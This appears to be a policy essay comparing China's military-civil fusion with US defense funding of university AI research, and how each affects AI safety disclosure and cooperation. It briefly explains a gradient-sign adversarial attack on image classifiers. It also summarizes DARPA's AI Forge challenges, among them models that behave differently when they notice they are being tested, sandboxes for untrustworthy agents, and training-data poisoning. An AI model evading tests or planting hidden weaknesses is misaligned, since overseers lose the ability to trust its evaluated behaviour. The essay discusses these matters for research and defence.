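# Military-civil fusion, US defense research funding and AI safety norms

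## What dual-use research integration means

Dual-use research produces results that serve both civilian and military purposes. Integration means arranging a state's funding, rules and institutions so that civilian research reaches its armed forces. China does this through military-civil fusion, a national strategy for sharing technology, people and facilities between the civilian economy and the military. The United States does it mainly through grants and contracts from the Pentagon (the Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War). Some of these come from the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk research. Both states want civilian work on artificial intelligence, including work meant to make AI safer.

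An attack on an image classifier shows how a single paper can serve both purposes. An image classifier is a program that labels pictures, for example as "stop sign" or "truck". It computes a score for every label from the values of the pixels and picks the highest. An attacker who has the program can calculate whether raising or lowering each pixel's value would increase the program's error, then change every pixel slightly in that direction. In a simple version, the altered picture is x + ε · sign(∇L), where x is the original picture, L measures the classifier's error on it, ∇L lists how steeply that error rises with each pixel, and ε is a number so small that a person sees no difference. The classifier may then mislabel a stop sign.

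For the maker of a driverless car, a paper describing this attack is a safety finding, meaning a result that shows how an AI system fails, how someone can attack it or how engineers can make it more reliable. The maker can add altered pictures to the training data and test the car again. An army whose targeting system relies on a similar classifier can learn about the same weakness in its own weapon from the same paper, unchanged, and its opponent gets a hint about how to paint a truck so that the weapon misclassifies it. The White House's budget and science offices, OMB and OSTP (2025), listed adversarial robustness, the ability to withstand such attacks, among their areas of emphasis for federal AI research, along with the interpretability and controllability of AI systems. Safety researchers work on all three.

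Some AI safety findings are riskier to share than others. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) notes that some safety techniques also make models perform better, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. Testing whether a model could help someone build a biological or nuclear weapon raises a different problem, because the testers may have to handle sensitive security information. The paper identifies lower risks in methods for verifying what others do with AI. A single rule for all AI research will therefore be too strict for some of it and too loose for the rest.

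### Three norms and a causal chain

An AI safety norm is a shared expectation about how people test AI, what they disclose and which uses they refuse. Military funding bears on three of these norms. People who find a failure should disclose it, so that anyone running a similar system can repair it. Researchers, universities and companies should be able to turn down a military project without punishment from governments or employers. And safety methods should spread across borders, even between rival countries. The weak form of this last norm requires what Bucknall and colleagues call coordination, in which parties pursue common goals in parallel. The strong form requires what they call collaboration, in which parties do the work jointly.

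None of this means researchers must publish everything. Someone who withholds the details of a test for weapons knowledge may be doing so for safety. Secrecy is harder to judge when it keeps a fix from people who need it.

Defense money might weaken such norms by changing how researchers work. Funding terms and legal duties set conditions on who may work on a project and who may read its results. Researchers respond by dropping a foreign colleague, holding back a paper or picking another topic. If enough of them do this for long enough, newcomers learn it as the ordinary way to work, and it becomes a norm.

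Each of these steps can fail. An agency may write a condition into its contracts and never enforce it. A company may withhold a result for commercial reasons unrelated to the military. Researchers may comply with a rule for years while thinking it wrong, which makes compliance a habit but not a shared expectation. American scientists and their government fought over many of these steps in the late 1970s and early 1980s, and the resulting policy still governs federal research.

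### The Cold War dispute over scientific secrecy

Wallerstein's *The Historical Context of National Security Concerns About Science and Technology* (1982) recounts that by the mid-1970s, the gap between basic physics and factory production in microelectronics had narrowed, and a growing share of new technology had both military and civilian uses. A Pentagon task force under J. Fred Bucy, the president of Texas Instruments, argued that export controls should focus more on design and manufacturing know-how and less on most finished products. People can pass on know-how in conversation, so this reasoning led to controls on scientific talks. Under the arms export rules, disclosing technical data to a foreigner at a symposium inside the United States came to count as an export. In February 1980, soon after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, the organizers of a conference on bubble memory, a type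 of computer storage, learned that they needed an export license to admit scientists from the communist bloc.

The best-known clash came in August 1982, at an optical engineering symposium in San Diego. Shortly before the talks, Pentagon officials had researchers withdraw papers on unclassified work that the Pentagon had funded, citing the presence of Soviet scientists. Ackland and Atlas (1982), in *U.S. Effort to Protect Research May Kill It Off, Scientists Fear*, put the number at more than 90 of some 500 papers. The magazine Science News put it at about 100, and the physicist Dale Corson, a former president of Cornell University, at nearly 150 in *What price security?* (1983). Hajime Sakai, a physicist at the University of Massachusetts, had to pull two papers, and told reporters that everything in them came from open literature or from his group's own experiment. A Pentagon official,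 Stephen Bryen, said the action had averted "a significant security disaster". Corson expected many of the papers to appear in the published proceedings anyway, so the withdrawals would have delayed those papers and reduced their audience without suppressing them.

Conditions like these changed conduct in different ways. Ackland and Atlas reported that major universities declined to join a $225 million Pentagon program on very-high-speed integrated circuits because it limited publication and kept foreign nationals off the work. Several scientific societies protested against the exclusion of unclassified papers from conferences, while a few adopted a kind of self-censorship, according to Physics Today in January 1987. According to *Putting Science in the Dark*, a 1985 Los Angeles Times editorial, researchers at another optics meeting had accepted prepublication review (a sponsor's right to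 clear a text before it appears) to get their grants, and their chances of future grants could depend on complying quietly. That is a reason to expect silence, but it does not establish that anyone lost a grant by speaking up.

Cryptography came closest to the end of the chain. In about 1978 a young researcher in Milwaukee applied to patent a cryptographic invention and eventually received a postcard telling him that his research was now secret and that he must not discuss it. After an outcry, cryptographers and the National Security Agency, the US signals intelligence service, agreed that researchers would voluntarily send their papers to the agency at the same time as to a journal. By Corson's account, they had submitted some 50 papers by early 1983, and the agency had suggested changes to a couple. A few cryptographers refused to take part, but most seemed to accept the arrangement. Corson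 doubted that it would spread to other fields, because cryptography was so small that everyone in it knew everyone else. AI research today is a much larger field.

Corson had by then chaired a national inquiry into the whole question. The Pentagon was one of its sponsors, and its terms of reference named artificial intelligence as one field it might examine. The resulting report, the National Academies' *Scientific Communication and National Security* (1982), acknowledged a substantial flow of American technology to the Soviet Union but concluded that universities and open scientific communication accounted for very little of it. The panel preferred "security by accomplishment" to security by secrecy: a country that innovates quickly stays ahead even though its rivals read its journals. It recommended no limits at all on university research unless a technology met every one of these criteria:

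- the technology is advancing fast, and little time passes between a basic discovery and its practical use;
- it has identifiable direct military applications, or it is dual-use and involves production techniques;
- its transfer would give the Soviet Union a significant military benefit in the near term;
- the United States is the only source, or the other possible sources are friendly countries with equally secure controls.

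The attack on the image classifier would easily meet the first of these and perhaps the second. It would almost certainly fail the last, because researchers in many countries, including China, can discover such attacks themselves.

The panel would have allowed milder contract terms in the few cases that met all four criteria but did not warrant classification. An agency could bar nationals of named countries from a project, or take 60 days to ask for changes to a manuscript, but the university would have the final say on publication.

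### Fundamental research and the directive of 1985

President Reagan settled the dispute, at least on paper, with National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189), dated 21 September 1985 and announced six days later. The directive, *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information* (1985), defines fundamental research as basic and applied research in science and engineering whose results "ordinarily are published and shared broadly within the scientific community". It distinguishes this from proprietary research and from industrial development, design and production, where secrecy is usual. Its policy is that "to the maximum extent possible, the products of fundamental research remain unrestricted". To restrict research it considers dangerous, an agency must classify it. The agency must consider classification before making the award, although it can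 also review the project later. The directive does not provide for the milder contract terms that Corson's panel would have accepted.

Lewis Branscomb, then chief scientist at IBM, welcomed the policy in Physics Today's *Ensuring that fundamental research remains unrestricted* but identified two ways around it. An agency can classify the project, which would lead many universities to turn it down, or it can rely on the directive's exception for existing statutes, which include the export control laws that had caused the trouble in San Diego. Branscomb thought the second route needed closer watching.

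The word "ordinarily" is a weakness in the definition. Research counts as fundamental because people in the field usually publish it, so the protection depends on custom. If AI researchers began to withhold certain kinds of results, an official could reasonably argue that those results no longer fall under the definition. The directive also covers only federally funded research, so it gives no assurance to an AI company that studies its own models with its own money.

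In this case influence also ran backwards along the causal chain, from scientists to the government. Scientists already expected openness, and after they protested and universities turned down money, the government changed its conditions. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Research Security Policies* (2025) describes the framework as having "largely persisted". It also reports that JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government, reaffirmed the framework's principles in 2024 while listing Chinese military-civil fusion among the things that had changed since 1985. DARPA still quotes the definition in its own publication policy. A body of rules about people has grown up around the directive. The Congressional Research Service describes current research security policy as mostly addressing researchers' foreign relationships and behavior rather than the information itself.

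### Comparing like with like

*The foundation for innovation under military-civil fusion* (Fritz, 2021) traces the Chinese term to a 2007 speech by Hu Jintao, then China's leader, and says the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces, made it a national strategy in 2015. The strategy covers companies, universities and research institutes across the economy, while DARPA is a single funding agency. A comparison of the two will show China militarizing far more of its research, partly because the American counterpart is so small.

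The American effort is much wider than DARPA. The White House's *National Security Science and Technology Strategy* (2026) directs agencies across the government to help federally funded researchers understand national security needs, and to let strong performers spend part of their time on those needs. In May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight AI companies to put their systems on its classified networks, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). The two systems still differ in structure and in what the law can demand of people, but those differences are visible only when comparing institutions of the same kind.

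Defense-run laboratories work in secret in both China and the United States, so comparing a Chinese military laboratory with an American campus would mostly measure the difference between two types of institution. In 1982, the National Academies gave two reasons for treating civilian universities separately: they train the next generation through research, so limits on research also damage teaching, and they have never built the broad access controls that other research institutions have. Private firms keep trade secrets whether or not they have military customers, which makes it hard to tell how much secrecy a military contract adds.

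Some institutions fit more than one of these categories. China's "Seven Sons of National Defense" are universities with degree students, but they answer to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and, as Fritz notes, have deep roots in the defense industry. Treating them as typical of Chinese universities would exaggerate the military's presence on ordinary campuses. The closest American equivalent, though a loose one, is the off-campus facility where some universities do classified work.

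### What public records leave out

Public procurement records in the United States and China omit secret contracts, so a count of published contracts gives only a minimum for military AI work. The count may also distort comparisons between the two countries, because outsiders cannot tell which government hides the larger share. In 1982, Corson's panel at the National Academies recognized part of this problem and recommended that the US government record and tabulate every restriction it placed on scientific communication through contracts. The panel's central finding rests partly on intelligence briefings, and the public cannot read the classified version of its subpanel's report.

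Much of the available material on the Chinese side describes intentions. For example, in March 2020 the president of the Beijing Institute of Technology, one of the Seven Sons, said that universities should drive basic research for military-civil fusion and seek cooperation with the military. The speech is good evidence of what officials wanted to hear, but it does little to establish what any laboratory did. In 2021, Fritz found it difficult to judge whether the strategy would succeed.

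Restraint is harder to document than funding in both countries, because a researcher who decides not to write up a result, or not to answer a colleague abroad, leaves no record. The San Diego papers became public knowledge because they were already on a printed program when the Pentagon stepped in, and even then counts of them ranged from 90 to 150.

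## How China brings civilian AI research into military work

Chinese leaders have tried to connect civilian industry with the armed forces since Mao Zedong's time, and military-civil fusion is the latest version of the idea. Contracts are better evidence of what laboratories do than official texts, which describe what planners want. The People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, advertised some of its contracts online in 2023 and 2024, and researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) collected thousands of its notices about AI.

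### From national strategy to the 15th Five-Year Plan

Under Deng Xiaoping, technology and factory capacity mostly moved out of the military. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025) describes how Deng's policy of "civil-military integration" encouraged state-owned arms makers to produce civilian goods from 1978. Military-civil fusion covers transfers in both directions, with more emphasis on bringing civilian technology into the armed forces. Fritz adds that, unlike Deng's policy, it coordinates the military and local governments from the national level.

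On 12 March 2015, Xi Jinping demanded that officials carry out fusion as part of national strategy, according to *中共現階段「軍民融合」發展戰略之研究* (Chen 2018), a study in a Taiwanese military journal. Under a 2016 national innovation strategy, companies, research institutes, universities and social organizations were expected to set up platforms for joint defense research. In 2017 Xi created a central commission for fusion. Ge describes its job as coordinating central and local government, arms makers, private firms and the PLA. That autumn, the Communist Party's congress listed fusion among seven national strategies and wrote it into the Party charter, according to *习近平军民融合发展战略思想形成与发展初探* (Luan, Xue and Tang 2018).

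The phrase "military-civil fusion" then began to disappear. It is absent from the 14th Five-Year Plan of 2021 and from the report to the 2022 Party congress. Defense One's *China’s Military-Civil Fusion Strategy* (2021) noted that the term had all but vanished from official documents while Beijing strengthened and extended the policy. McFaul and colleagues also noticed the decline but found the reasons unclear. Officials kept using a substitute, "integrated national strategic system and capabilities". Liu, in *全面理解和把握习近平关于推动军民融合深度发展重要论述*, quotes a 2019 Party plenum that called for this and for faster fusion in the same sentence.

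China's legislature approved the 15th Five-Year Plan on 12 March 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *China's 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026). Chapter 56 of the plan does not use the term "military-civil fusion", but its proposals are easy to recognize as that policy. It calls for joint planning between the military and local authorities, shared resources, common military and civilian standards, and a better "green channel" (a fast lane through ordinary administrative procedures) for advanced civilian technology to enter military use. Chapter 55 calls for faster development of unmanned, intelligent combat forces.

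*New Five-Year Plan Could Boost PLA Combat Power* (Tang, 2026) compares this plan with those of 2016 and 2021. Much of the language on fusion is repeated from the earlier plans, but the green channel is new, as is a demand that the military report its requirements to civilian authorities. Tang reads the repetition as a sign that earlier reforms fell short, although the government has issued more binding regulations alongside this plan than it did before. Beijing has not dropped the policy, even though a count of mentions of its name would suggest otherwise.

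### The path of a project

To advertise a project openly, a PLA unit publishes a request for proposals, which describes what it wants and invites bids. In *China's Military AI Wish List*, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) examined more than 9,000 AI-related requests from 2023 and 2024, which are no longer online. One unit wanted a system that could control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. Others wanted software to predict political events, or tools to make and detect deepfakes. The researchers found no requests for major weapons systems. Most budgets were small and the schedules short, often three to six months, which suggests that the PLA was buying experiments and prototypes. Probasco and colleagues think the buyers described sensitive uses so openly in order to reach commercial companies outside the traditional arms industry.

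Xinmin Weekly (2025), a Shanghai news magazine, describes how companies find this work. The PLA runs a procurement website for weapons and equipment, and the state arms groups run their own tender platforms. Private firms can compete in open or invitation-only tenders. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology also compiles a catalogue of recommended technologies and holds events to match military needs with private suppliers.

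A bidder needs credentials as well as a good product. The permits a private company must hold depend on how secret and sensitive the contract is, according to CSET's *Opinions on Measures to Accelerate the Absorption of Leading Private Enterprises* (2014), a translation of a Chinese policy document. Inspectors also keep checking approved suppliers. The current rules for these checks are in the CMC Equipment Development Department's *装备承制单位质量管理体系与资格监督要求* (2023), a military standard on contractors' quality systems and qualifications that took effect in October 2023.

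For a university, much of the work is administrative. Nankai University's *先进技术科研项目服务手册* (2025) is a handbook for staff who want what the university calls "advanced technology" projects. It takes them through these steps:

- getting the university's approval to apply;
- supplying a secrecy certificate and a quality-system certificate if the customer asks for them;
- collecting audit reports, balance sheets, and proof of tax and social insurance payments;
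- preparing classified documents and passing a secrecy review;
- getting approval for the contract, registering the project and receiving the money;
- arranging any subcontracts and closing the project.

The name does not include the word "defense", but given the secrecy and quality certificates, the most likely customers are military. Nankai is a civilian university in Tianjin with no reputation for weapons research.

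Tsinghua University's filing rules for defense research (2025) require staff to keep the original contracts, tables of funds paid out and certificates of acceptance for finished work. Staff must also keep application guides and project approvals that higher authorities send to the university, and framework agreements with defense organizations. Some projects therefore reach Tsinghua through official programs or standing partnerships, and these need not appear on any public tender site.

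McFaul and colleagues explain that a supplier who completes a publicly tendered contract may gain access to later contracts that are unpublished, by invitation only or reserved for a single source. Outsiders are therefore likely to find less of a laboratory's work as it gets closer to the military.

### What the award notices record

After choosing a supplier, the buyer may publish an award notice. The notice names the product or service and the winner, and about three quarters of notices also give the price. McFaul and colleagues gathered 2,857 AI-related notices that the PLA published between January 2023 and December 2024. They searched for Chinese keywords, then sorted the results twice, once with a longer keyword list and once with OpenAI's language model GPT-4.1-mini. A person decided the cases where the two methods disagreed.

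The definition of AI used for these contracts is broad. It excludes medical systems but includes drones, data processing, virtual reality platforms and hardware that might run AI software. Some of the contracts probably have little to do with what a university department would call AI research.

The 2,090 notices with a price add up to $535.5 million, or about $256,000 each, which is small next to China's military spending of several hundred billion dollars a year. The PLA published 1,039 notices between May and December 2023 and 1,249 in the same months of 2024, a rise of about 20 percent (the study gives 16 percent, apparently because of an arithmetic error). A gap in the records for early 2023 prevents a comparison of the full years.

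Of the 3,789 organizations that appeared as bidders, 1,560 won at least one contract. McFaul and colleagues looked into the background of the 338 that won two or more, crediting a subsidiary's contracts to its parent. They sorted these organizations by what each discloses about its ownership.

| Type of organization | Number | Disclosed contract value | Average contract | Contracts without a price |
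|---|---|---|---|---|
| State-owned enterprises | 40 | $242.9 million | $747,340 | 21% |
| Companies declaring no state ownership | 243 | $100.8 million | $170,048 | 22% |
| Universities and research institutes | 55 | $43.4 million | $161,438 | 36% |

Companies that declare no state ownership make up nearly three quarters of the 338. They won 764 contracts, more than either of the other groups. Most are young and small. Two thirds were founded after 2010, including 73 from 2015 to 2017, when Xi was promoting fusion. But China's technology industry was also booming in those years, and the study does not claim that the policy created these firms.

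State-owned enterprises took about 63 percent of the disclosed value in the table, and more than half of their share went to their own research institutes. The biggest winner among them, China Electronics Technology Group Corporation, won 90 contracts from 155 bids. Eleven of the fifteen organizations with the most awards were either state-owned enterprises or research institutions with defense ties. Many private suppliers have entered the market, mostly for small jobs.

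"No declared state ownership" is also a weaker label than "private", because companies in this group can still have ties to the state. The one with the most awards, iFlytek Digital, won 20 contracts, including one for a speech processing and translation system. Until 2021 it was a subsidiary of iFlytek, a large AI company with links to the state-run Chinese Academy of Sciences. iFlytek then reportedly sold its shares to a group that included its own executives. Sichuan Tengden, a drone maker with six contracts, received large investments from two regional governments. A former deputy director of a state aircraft design institute founded it in 2016, and it has since sold a complete combat drone to the PLA Rocket Force. Until recently, only state-owned enterprises could expect to sell the PLA a finished weapon.

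State-owned enterprises won 63 percent of their recorded bids, and each of the other two groups won 61 percent. These similar rates don't establish that competition is fair. A notice lists at most the three strongest bidders, so the rates leave out a small company that regularly finishes fifth. They also leave out companies that lacked the certificates to bid.

The study's largest omission is classified purchases. McFaul and colleagues acknowledge this and do not claim that their sample represents all of the PLA's AI purchases. The sample probably overstates the share of newcomers, since the PLA advertises openly partly to find them and can approach established suppliers privately. The study also does not categorize the more than 1,200 organizations that won only once. Award notices do not show whether the supplier delivered, whether the product was any good or whether a military unit ever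 used it.

### Defense universities, civilian contractors and the rest

The universities known as the Seven Sons of National Defense exist partly to do weapons research. All seven won AI contracts, 114 in total. Northwestern Polytechnical University in Xi'an won 33, including one worth almost $700,000 to design and verify "a certain model algorithm". Nanjing University of Science and Technology teaches courses on target recognition and intelligent rocket systems. Military work is unsurprising at these seven universities and at those the PLA or the security ministries run directly.

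Civilian universities answer to the Ministry of Education, a provincial or local government, or another agency outside the security services, but some do a good deal of military work. Shanghai Jiao Tong University won 15 AI contracts, more than Harbin Engineering University (10) or Nanjing University of Science and Technology (9), both among the Seven Sons. Tsinghua won seven. Shanghai Jiao Tong and Tsinghua also have cooperation agreements with state arms makers, and in 2022 Shanghai Jiao Tong's president publicly praised the university's work for military-civil fusion.

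Other civilian winners had no well-known defense ties. McFaul and colleagues checked the 51 universities with two or more awards against the China Defence Universities Tracker, a database in which the Australian Strategic Policy Institute rates the risk of working with Chinese institutions. The institute rated 29 of them as high or very high risk and 14 as medium or low, and did not list the other eight. East China Normal University, rated low risk, won five contracts, including one for software that helps unmanned vehicles interpret their surroundings. Nankai, also rated low risk, won three. Beijing University of Technology, which is not in the tracker, also won three, including one for a hardware prototype to help swarms of unmanned vehicles navigate together.

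Several civilian universities won contracts on problems that AI safety researchers also study. Beijing Jiaotong University agreed to build a module for analyzing uncertainty in deep reinforcement learning, a method in which a program learns by trial and error. Such a module could help engineers judge when to distrust the program. Shanghai Jiao Tong agreed to research how to control a neural network that makes decisions. Tsinghua's work included software to generate "adversarial" virtual targets for drones, which McFaul and colleagues think may help test drones' targeting systems. "Adversarial" may refer here to inputs that fool a model, such as an altered stop sign that an image classifier misreads, but the Chinese word can also mean "combat". Outsiders have little more than the project titles, so they cannot tell whether such a project produced a safety finding, or whether secrecy rules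 would allow the university to publish it.

The great majority of Chinese universities are not among the 51. Many of them may do no military work, but their absence doesn't prove it. A university could also be missing because it won only one contract, because its contracts are classified, or because its projects came from a ministry in the way Tsinghua's filing rules describe.

The same caution applies inside a university. Seven AI contracts in two years show that some people at Tsinghua work for the PLA, but researchers in other laboratories on campus may have no connection with that work and may not know about it.

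### How far fusion reaches

The broadest claim about military-civil fusion is that every Chinese laboratory serves the military. Specialists rarely say this outright, but governments and think tanks have come close. In November 2020 President Trump banned American investment in companies tied to the Chinese military on the ground that nominally private firms directly supported China's military, intelligence and security agencies, according to Yang's summary of the order in *中共軍民融合政策下近年軍工產業發展之法制分析* (2021). *CDUT Monthly Newsletter May 2026* (2026), from the Australian think tank ASPI, describes universities as the strategy's "primary transmission belt".

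The argument for the claim is mainly that officials could redirect a laboratory to military work, so its current customers hardly matter. Chinese law obliges organizations to assist the state with defense and intelligence. Party committees lead the public universities, and many private companies also have a Party organization. The 15th Five-Year Plan calls for extending Party organizations to more new kinds of business and improving Party work in private firms. State support also creates dependence. The state funds public universities, and according to Xinmin Weekly, local governments in areas such as Chengdu and Xi'an offer private military suppliers special funds, research space and shared equipment.

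These facts show that a Chinese laboratory would find it hard to rely on the law or its own management for protection if officials wanted its help, but not that officials have asked for it. Having a Party organization does not show that a laboratory does military work, since Chinese hospitals and primary schools have them too. Government funding does not show this either, because a government that pays for nearly all public research also pays for civilian work such as cancer research.

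The case against the claim rests on how the system works in practice. McFaul and colleagues describe organizations that choose to bid in the hope of later contracts, better profit margins, subsidies and a good reputation. They also report that newcomers face high barriers and that the state protects its own arms makers from competition, especially in major weapons. Tang goes further and argues that civilian firms remain shut out of the defense supply chain. In 2019 the PLA's own newspaper warned that participation was slow or had even stalled in some regions. Tang notes that officials were still trying to streamline the certificates suppliers need in 2025. Fritz judged in 2021 that the strategy was at an early stage.

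These admissions deserve some weight, since a military newspaper has little reason to invent failures in a policy that Xi personally promotes. The green channel in the new plan is further evidence, because the government would not need a fast track for civilian laboratories' work if those laboratories already served the PLA routinely.

Xinmin Weekly gives a rosier account, in which common standards guarantee fair competition between private and state-owned suppliers. It cites a report by AVIC Securities, a broker within a state arms group, which counted 143 listed companies that had entered the military market from the civilian side by 2024, up from 25 in 2014. China's mainland stock exchanges list more than 5,000 companies. The magazine adds that private firms used to supply only ordinary components but are moving toward whole systems, and that a few have begun to take overall responsibility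 for a project. The number of companies entering the market has grown fast, but from such a low base that Tang's complaints can still be true.

Geography also counts against the claim. Of the 338 repeat winners in CSET's study, only five are headquartered in Zhejiang, the province where Alibaba and DeepSeek are based and one of China's most active AI centers. Beijing, which is home to ministries and arms makers, has 97. If fusion had absorbed civilian AI evenly, Zhejiang should have many more.

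A laboratory can also be useful to the PLA without working for it. Probasco and colleagues found evidence that the PLA uses Chinese large language models, and a military engineer can download an openly released model as easily as anyone else. If "serving the military" includes publishing something that soldiers later use, the claim is true of a great many Chinese laboratories, and of American ones for the same reason, so it no longer identifies anything specific to military-civil fusion.

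McFaul and Bresnick, who compiled the award notices, draw different lessons from them. McFaul told The Wall Street Journal that the range of technologies showed America has limited ability to constrain China's military modernization. Bresnick worried about the response, as CSET reported: "There's a lot of momentum toward the sledgehammer approach because it's easy." In their joint study, they warn that blanket restrictions on working with Chinese universities could disrupt productive research.

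On present evidence, the claim wrongly describes what Chinese laboratories do. The PLA buys AI from a wide and growing range of civilian suppliers, including universities that outsiders had considered harmless, but it struggles to attract many others. It is harder to establish whether a laboratory could refuse a direct request from the PLA, because tender records list only the organizations that chose to bid.

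## How US defense money reaches university AI research

The Chinese universities in the PLA's award notices were mostly selling products such as software modules or prototypes. American universities deal with the Pentagon mainly as applicants for research money. Computer scientists depend on that money more than most of their colleagues do, and some of it pays for AI safety research.

### The Pentagon's share of academic computer science

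The National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics (NCSES), a unit of the National Science Foundation (NSF), runs a yearly census of research spending at American colleges and universities. In fiscal year 2024, the Pentagon supplied $1.15 billion, or 44 percent, of the $2.60 billion in federal money that universities spent on computer and information sciences, according to NCSES's *Federally financed higher education R&D expenditures* (2025). NSF, the main civilian funder of the field, came second.

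| Federal funder | Computer and information sciences | Share | All fields | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon | $1,151 million | 44% | $10,174 million | 16% |
| National Science Foundation | $910 million | 35% | $7,174 million | 11% |
| Health and Human Services | $214 million | 8% | $35,500 million | 55% |
| Department of Energy | $77 million | 3% | $2,941 million | 5% |
| All others | $245 million | 9% | $8,851 million | 14% |

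Avoiding military money is harder for computer scientists than for biologists, who can apply to a very large civilian funder. Computer scientists can apply to the National Science Foundation (NSF), but it spends less on their field than the Pentagon does.

These percentages cover only federal money, but universities, states, businesses and charities also pay for research. Across all fields, federal agencies paid for 55 percent of the $117.7 billion total in NCSES's *Higher education R&D expenditures, by source of funds*. If the federal share is the same in computer science, the Pentagon pays for about a quarter of that research. The computer science category also includes much work unrelated to AI, such as databases, and leaves out AI research in engineering departments.

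### Routes onto campus

DARPA is the best-known source. It hires program managers for a few years at a time, and each builds programs around a technical goal. The Office of Naval Research, the Army Research Office and the Air Force Office of Scientific Research mostly support professors and small groups, who propose their own projects within broad areas of military interest. Much of this work is basic research, the earliest stage in the Pentagon's research budget. The Science Coalition (2025), which lobbies for research universities, says that nearly half of the Pentagon's basic research money goes to universities.

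Some universities also run university-affiliated research centers, which are laboratories with a long-term Pentagon sponsor. The largest, Johns Hopkins University's Applied Physics Laboratory, employs thousands of people away from the main campus, many of them on classified projects. NCSES counts such centers as higher education in its tables of Pentagon research spending, and Johns Hopkins includes its laboratory's spending in what it reports to the university census. The 44 percent therefore probably overstates how much Pentagon money reaches ordinary computer science departments.

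The last route is a subcontract. A company or nonprofit wins a defense award and pays a university team to do part of the work. Some of the government's terms then pass to the university through flow-down clauses. The university's part can count as fundamental research even when the company's part does not. A professor on a subcontract may have little direct contact with the military sponsor.

### From a program manager's idea to a military user

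A DARPA program usually begins with a program manager who persuades the agency that a difficult goal is worth several years of funding. DARPA then publishes a solicitation, which describes the problem and invites proposals. Its offices also issue broader calls for ideas that fit no existing program. One of these, DARPA's *Information Innovation Office (I2O) Office-Wide* (2025), accepted proposals until the end of November 2026. A university team had to go through these steps:

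1. The team sends an abstract of at most five pages with its goals, technical approach, staff, cost and schedule.
2. DARPA invites a full proposal or explains why it is not interested. It does not review proposals that it did not invite.
3. The team submits a technical volume, a cost volume and a summary slide. It also states whether it considers the work fundamental research, although DARPA makes the final decision. Teams that want a grant for fundamental research fill in forms for a security review.
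4. Reviewers judge scientific merit first, then the contribution to DARPA's mission, the plans for resilient software and the realism of the costs.
5. DARPA chooses the type of award and negotiates the terms. The team can mark up a model agreement with the changes it wants.

The type of award affects how much control the government has. A grant supports research with little involvement from the agency, while a cooperative agreement involves the agency more. Under a procurement contract, the government buys something specific. DARPA can also use "other transaction" agreements, which are exempt from most standard procurement rules.

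Once work starts, the team reports its progress against milestones, which are often numerical, such as an error rate on a standard test. DARPA commonly splits a program into phases and may drop a team at the end of a phase if it has missed its targets.

DARPA has no troops and does not operate weapons, so another organization has to take over a successful result. DARPA's *AI Forge Program* (2026), a June request to universities, lists what the agency would accept as evidence of past transfers: licensed intellectual property, joint work with small businesses under two federal schemes, or integration into a "program of record", an established military acquisition program with its own funding. Many university projects end before any such transfer, with a paper and some code.

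Some safety research fits poorly with DARPA's preference for radical ideas. The office-wide call excluded work that mainly brings "evolutionary improvements". Repeating an old attack on new models to check whether a published defense still holds is useful safety work, but a researcher would have trouble describing it as revolutionary.

### Safety research before AI Forge

The same call invited research on offensive cyber operations and on trustworthy AI, which DARPA defined as systems that work competently, interact appropriately with people and "behave ethically and morally". DARPA had already run two large programs on problems that AI safety researchers study.

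The Explainable AI program ran from 2017 to 2021. Its teams developed ways to show why a model reached a decision, for example by marking the parts of a picture that most influenced the label, and tested these explanations on people. Users preferred systems with explanations, but the explanations improved their performance only when the task was hard enough that they needed help, and the effort of reading an explanation could make performance worse. Explanations helped most when the AI was wrong. The program also produced a public software toolkit.

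A second program, Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception, ran from 2020 to 2024 and worked on attacks like the altered stop sign. Its researchers built software for testing attacks and defenses under the same conditions, extended an open-source toolbox from IBM, and released photographs of printed patterns that fool object detectors. Anyone can use these tools. As the program ended, DARPA also passed some of its technology to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office. The researchers did not find a general guarantee of robustness, and DARPA still lists robustness to attack as an unsolved problem.

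### AI Forge

The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for a DARPA-led program on interpretability, control and adversarial robustness. In response, DARPA and NSF designed AI Forge with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a center at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) that works with companies on testing AI systems. NIST now calls the center the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, because the federal government has replaced the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon* (Terrill, 2026) reports that some experts find the new term more aspirational than accurate.

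In January 2026, DARPA held a workshop with eight leading AI companies, chief AI officers from more than fifteen military and intelligence agencies, and other officials. *AI Forge*, the report that followed, sets out 15 research challenges, five in each of three areas. Its description of the workshop mentions no university researchers. DARPA involved universities on 1 June, when it announced the program.

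Several of DARPA's interpretability challenges concern failures that are hard to explain. One is to find the mechanisms inside a model that cause a decision, so that operators can predict when the model will fail. Another is to trace a failure that appears only after a long series of actions, without access to the model's internals. DARPA also wants automated explanations that are checked for accuracy, because a fluent but false explanation could lead people to trust a system too much.

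In the report, AI control means techniques for building systems that reliably carry out human intent. DARPA wants models that recognize when they are uncertain and stop to ask a person. It also wants secure sandboxes that limit what an AI agent can do and are designed on the assumption that the agent may be untrustworthy. Another challenge is designing tests that predict behavior in real use, since capable agents may notice they are being tested and behave differently.

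The robustness challenges cover more than altered pictures. An attacker might slip a few manipulated files into a model's training data, creating a hidden weakness that appears only in certain situations. DARPA thinks it is probably impossible to check all the data in an internet-sized collection, so it asks researchers to limit the damage that bad data can do. Other challenges involve attackers who use AI to probe a system thousands of times per second, and groups of agents in which an enemy has taken over one member.

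Civilian safety researchers work on nearly all of these problems, and much of the report resembles a university safety group's work, apart from the references to missions and operators.

#### Terms for universities

DARPA gave universities three weeks to describe their abilities. It asked whether they could handle classified research, which defense companies they worked with and what technology they had already transferred. It also asked whether they had ever taken 30 days or less to sign a subcontract with government flow-down clauses. Universities that had not had to name the terms that usually caused delay, and DARPA gave publication restrictions as an example. A university that examined such restrictions carefully therefore had to report its caution as a possible source of delay.

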